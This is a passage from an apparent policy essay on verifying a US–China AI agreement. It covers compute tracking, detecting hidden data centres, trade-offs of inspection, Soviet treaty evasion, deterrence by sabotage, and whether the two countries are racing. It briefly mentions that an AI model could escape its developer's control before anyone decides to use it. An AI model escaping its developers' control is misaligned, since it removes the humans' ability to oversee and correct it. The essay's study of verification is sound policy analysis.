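Sales and ownership records provide another check. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest undeclared cluster, but satellites can usually detect clusters a hundredth that size.

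Researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, how the US and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after someone found a violation. Gan's model covers the response to a violation but assumes detection, so neither paper shows that the whole system would work.

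Detection may also become harder during an agreement. As researchers find more efficient algorithms, a dangerous project needs less computing power, and inspectors have to look for smaller sites. Gan holds the cost of monitoring fixed. If it rose each year, an agreement would end sooner than in Gan's example.

Governments could slow this trend by restricting research into better algorithms, but such a ban would be even harder to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to produce about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But researchers need much more computing power to confirm that an idea works at a large scale, so some of their later work would be easier to detect.

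Inspectors would therefore need to learn from people as well as machines. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Governments could also reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also work permanently inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have at power plants since 1978.

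These methods will become less useful if AI systems take over most of the research, because fewer people will know about a secret project. But Scher notes that intensively monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to a person.

### What inspection gives away

A country that is complying with an agreement may still have good reasons to refuse inspectors. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how the country's best models work, or where an attack on the site would do the most damage. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Less intrusive inspection protects the country's secrets but may miss cheating.

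Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not this loss of security. As a rough extension of the example, suppose each country loses another 0.5 in security by admitting inspectors, whether or not it cheats. The gain from the agreement then falls from 1.5 to 1.0, and the agreement ends shortly before month 6 instead of at month 18.9. If the loss is more than about 0.64, the countries never sign.

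Some forms of monitoring reveal less. Satellites need no access to a site, and arms control treaties since the 1970s have barred parties from interfering with each other's satellites and similar means of observation. For AI companies, Scher suggests an automated tool that would review research code and report to inspectors only whether the code broke the agreement. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the tool received all of the code and that nobody could get prohibited code past it. If such tools worked, they would reduce the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe.

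A country can break a treaty undetected if no one has the right to inspect it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme. Some of the work took place in closed cities that most maps omitted and ordinary Soviet citizens could not enter, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Other countries could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but the convention gave them no right to inspect the site.

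The lack of inspection may have misled the Soviets too. Soviet biologists, like the Manhattan Project's physicists before them, said that the danger of a rival catching up had encouraged them to put performance ahead of safety. But the US had ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Inspections might have shown the Soviets this, although a government set on having the weapons could have continued anyway.

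Few states have used biological weapons, even though the treaty against them is weak. One explanation is that such weapons are likely to infect the side that uses them. Fear of a shared disaster may therefore have kept states from using the weapons without keeping them from developing them. That fear would offer less protection with AI, because a model can escape its developer's control before anyone decides to use it as a weapon.

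The later Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at a facility. It also lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which that state has no right to refuse, but no country has ever requested one. A legal right to inspect may deter some cheating even if nobody uses it, but it is untested against a powerful state that refuses to admit inspectors.

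A country can also receive something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Similarly, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that forgo nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology. For AI, the leader might share medical or scientific tools. The pact is self-enforcing if the lagging country values continued access more than its chance of winning. The leader must also be willing to share knowledge that could help a rival, and it would still need a way to check whether the rival had kept its side.

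### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If a state tried to dominate others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference or cyberattacks, then strike the data centres if those failed. A state that expected this response would have little reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

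The threat of sabotage could deter cheating with less monitoring than the threat of a renewed race. In Gan's example, a state that cheats and is caught in time still gets a payoff of 1.0. If sabotage reduced that payoff to 0, a 22 percent chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating, compared with 32 percent under the threat of a renewed race. But the rival would still have to discover the project, and its threat to attack would have to be believable.

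*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt the threat. A cyberattack might not stop the project. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over work that looks harmless from outside, and leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to take that risk. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

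A government might still attack if it saw clear evidence that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, much as the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But it might not get that evidence until the rival was about to win, which would leave little time for sabotage. If it acted on weaker evidence, it could start a war over an ordinary commercial project.

The threat of sabotage could also make inspection harder. A list of data centres helps an inspector confirm that a country is keeping an agreement, but it also helps a military planner choose targets. Revealing its sites therefore causes a greater loss of security, of the kind Coe and Vaynman describe, for a country that expects sabotage, and gives it more reason to keep them secret. The proposal is most plausible as a last resort between states that already have good intelligence about each other, rather than as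 a substitute for that intelligence.

### Whether the US and China are racing

In September 2026, after Amodei published his plan to pace development, President Trump played down calls for an AI slowdown. He said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the US was leading China and would stay ahead. His administration has also said it wants "global AI dominance".

American policy has not always matched this language. The government has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) takes this as evidence that the US has not consistently tried to win a race. A government that put winning first would be unlikely to let its main rival buy the equipment it needed to compete.

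The evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence is weaker still. China could reach its goal of leading the world in AI by using it widely in factories and public services, without building superintelligence first. The paper doubts that China is racing because of China's public statements and actions, and because the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race are absent.

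The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the paper cites, goes further and concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and benefit from policies that help them compete. Some people who repeat the story probably believe it.

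China's public behavior is not conclusive evidence of restraint, because a government that wanted to surprise its rival would also avoid talking about a race. NBC News reported in October 2025 that people in China were beginning to discuss superintelligence.

The missile race of the 1950s began with a similar uncertainty, and the US responded to hundreds of missiles that did not exist. Inspections could prevent a repeat by letting China show that it has no programme to build superintelligence and the US show where its own companies have stopped. Whether or not it was racing, China could refuse inspections so that the US would not learn where its data centres are and how its models work. American officials would therefore need to be careful not to take a refusal as proof that China was racing.
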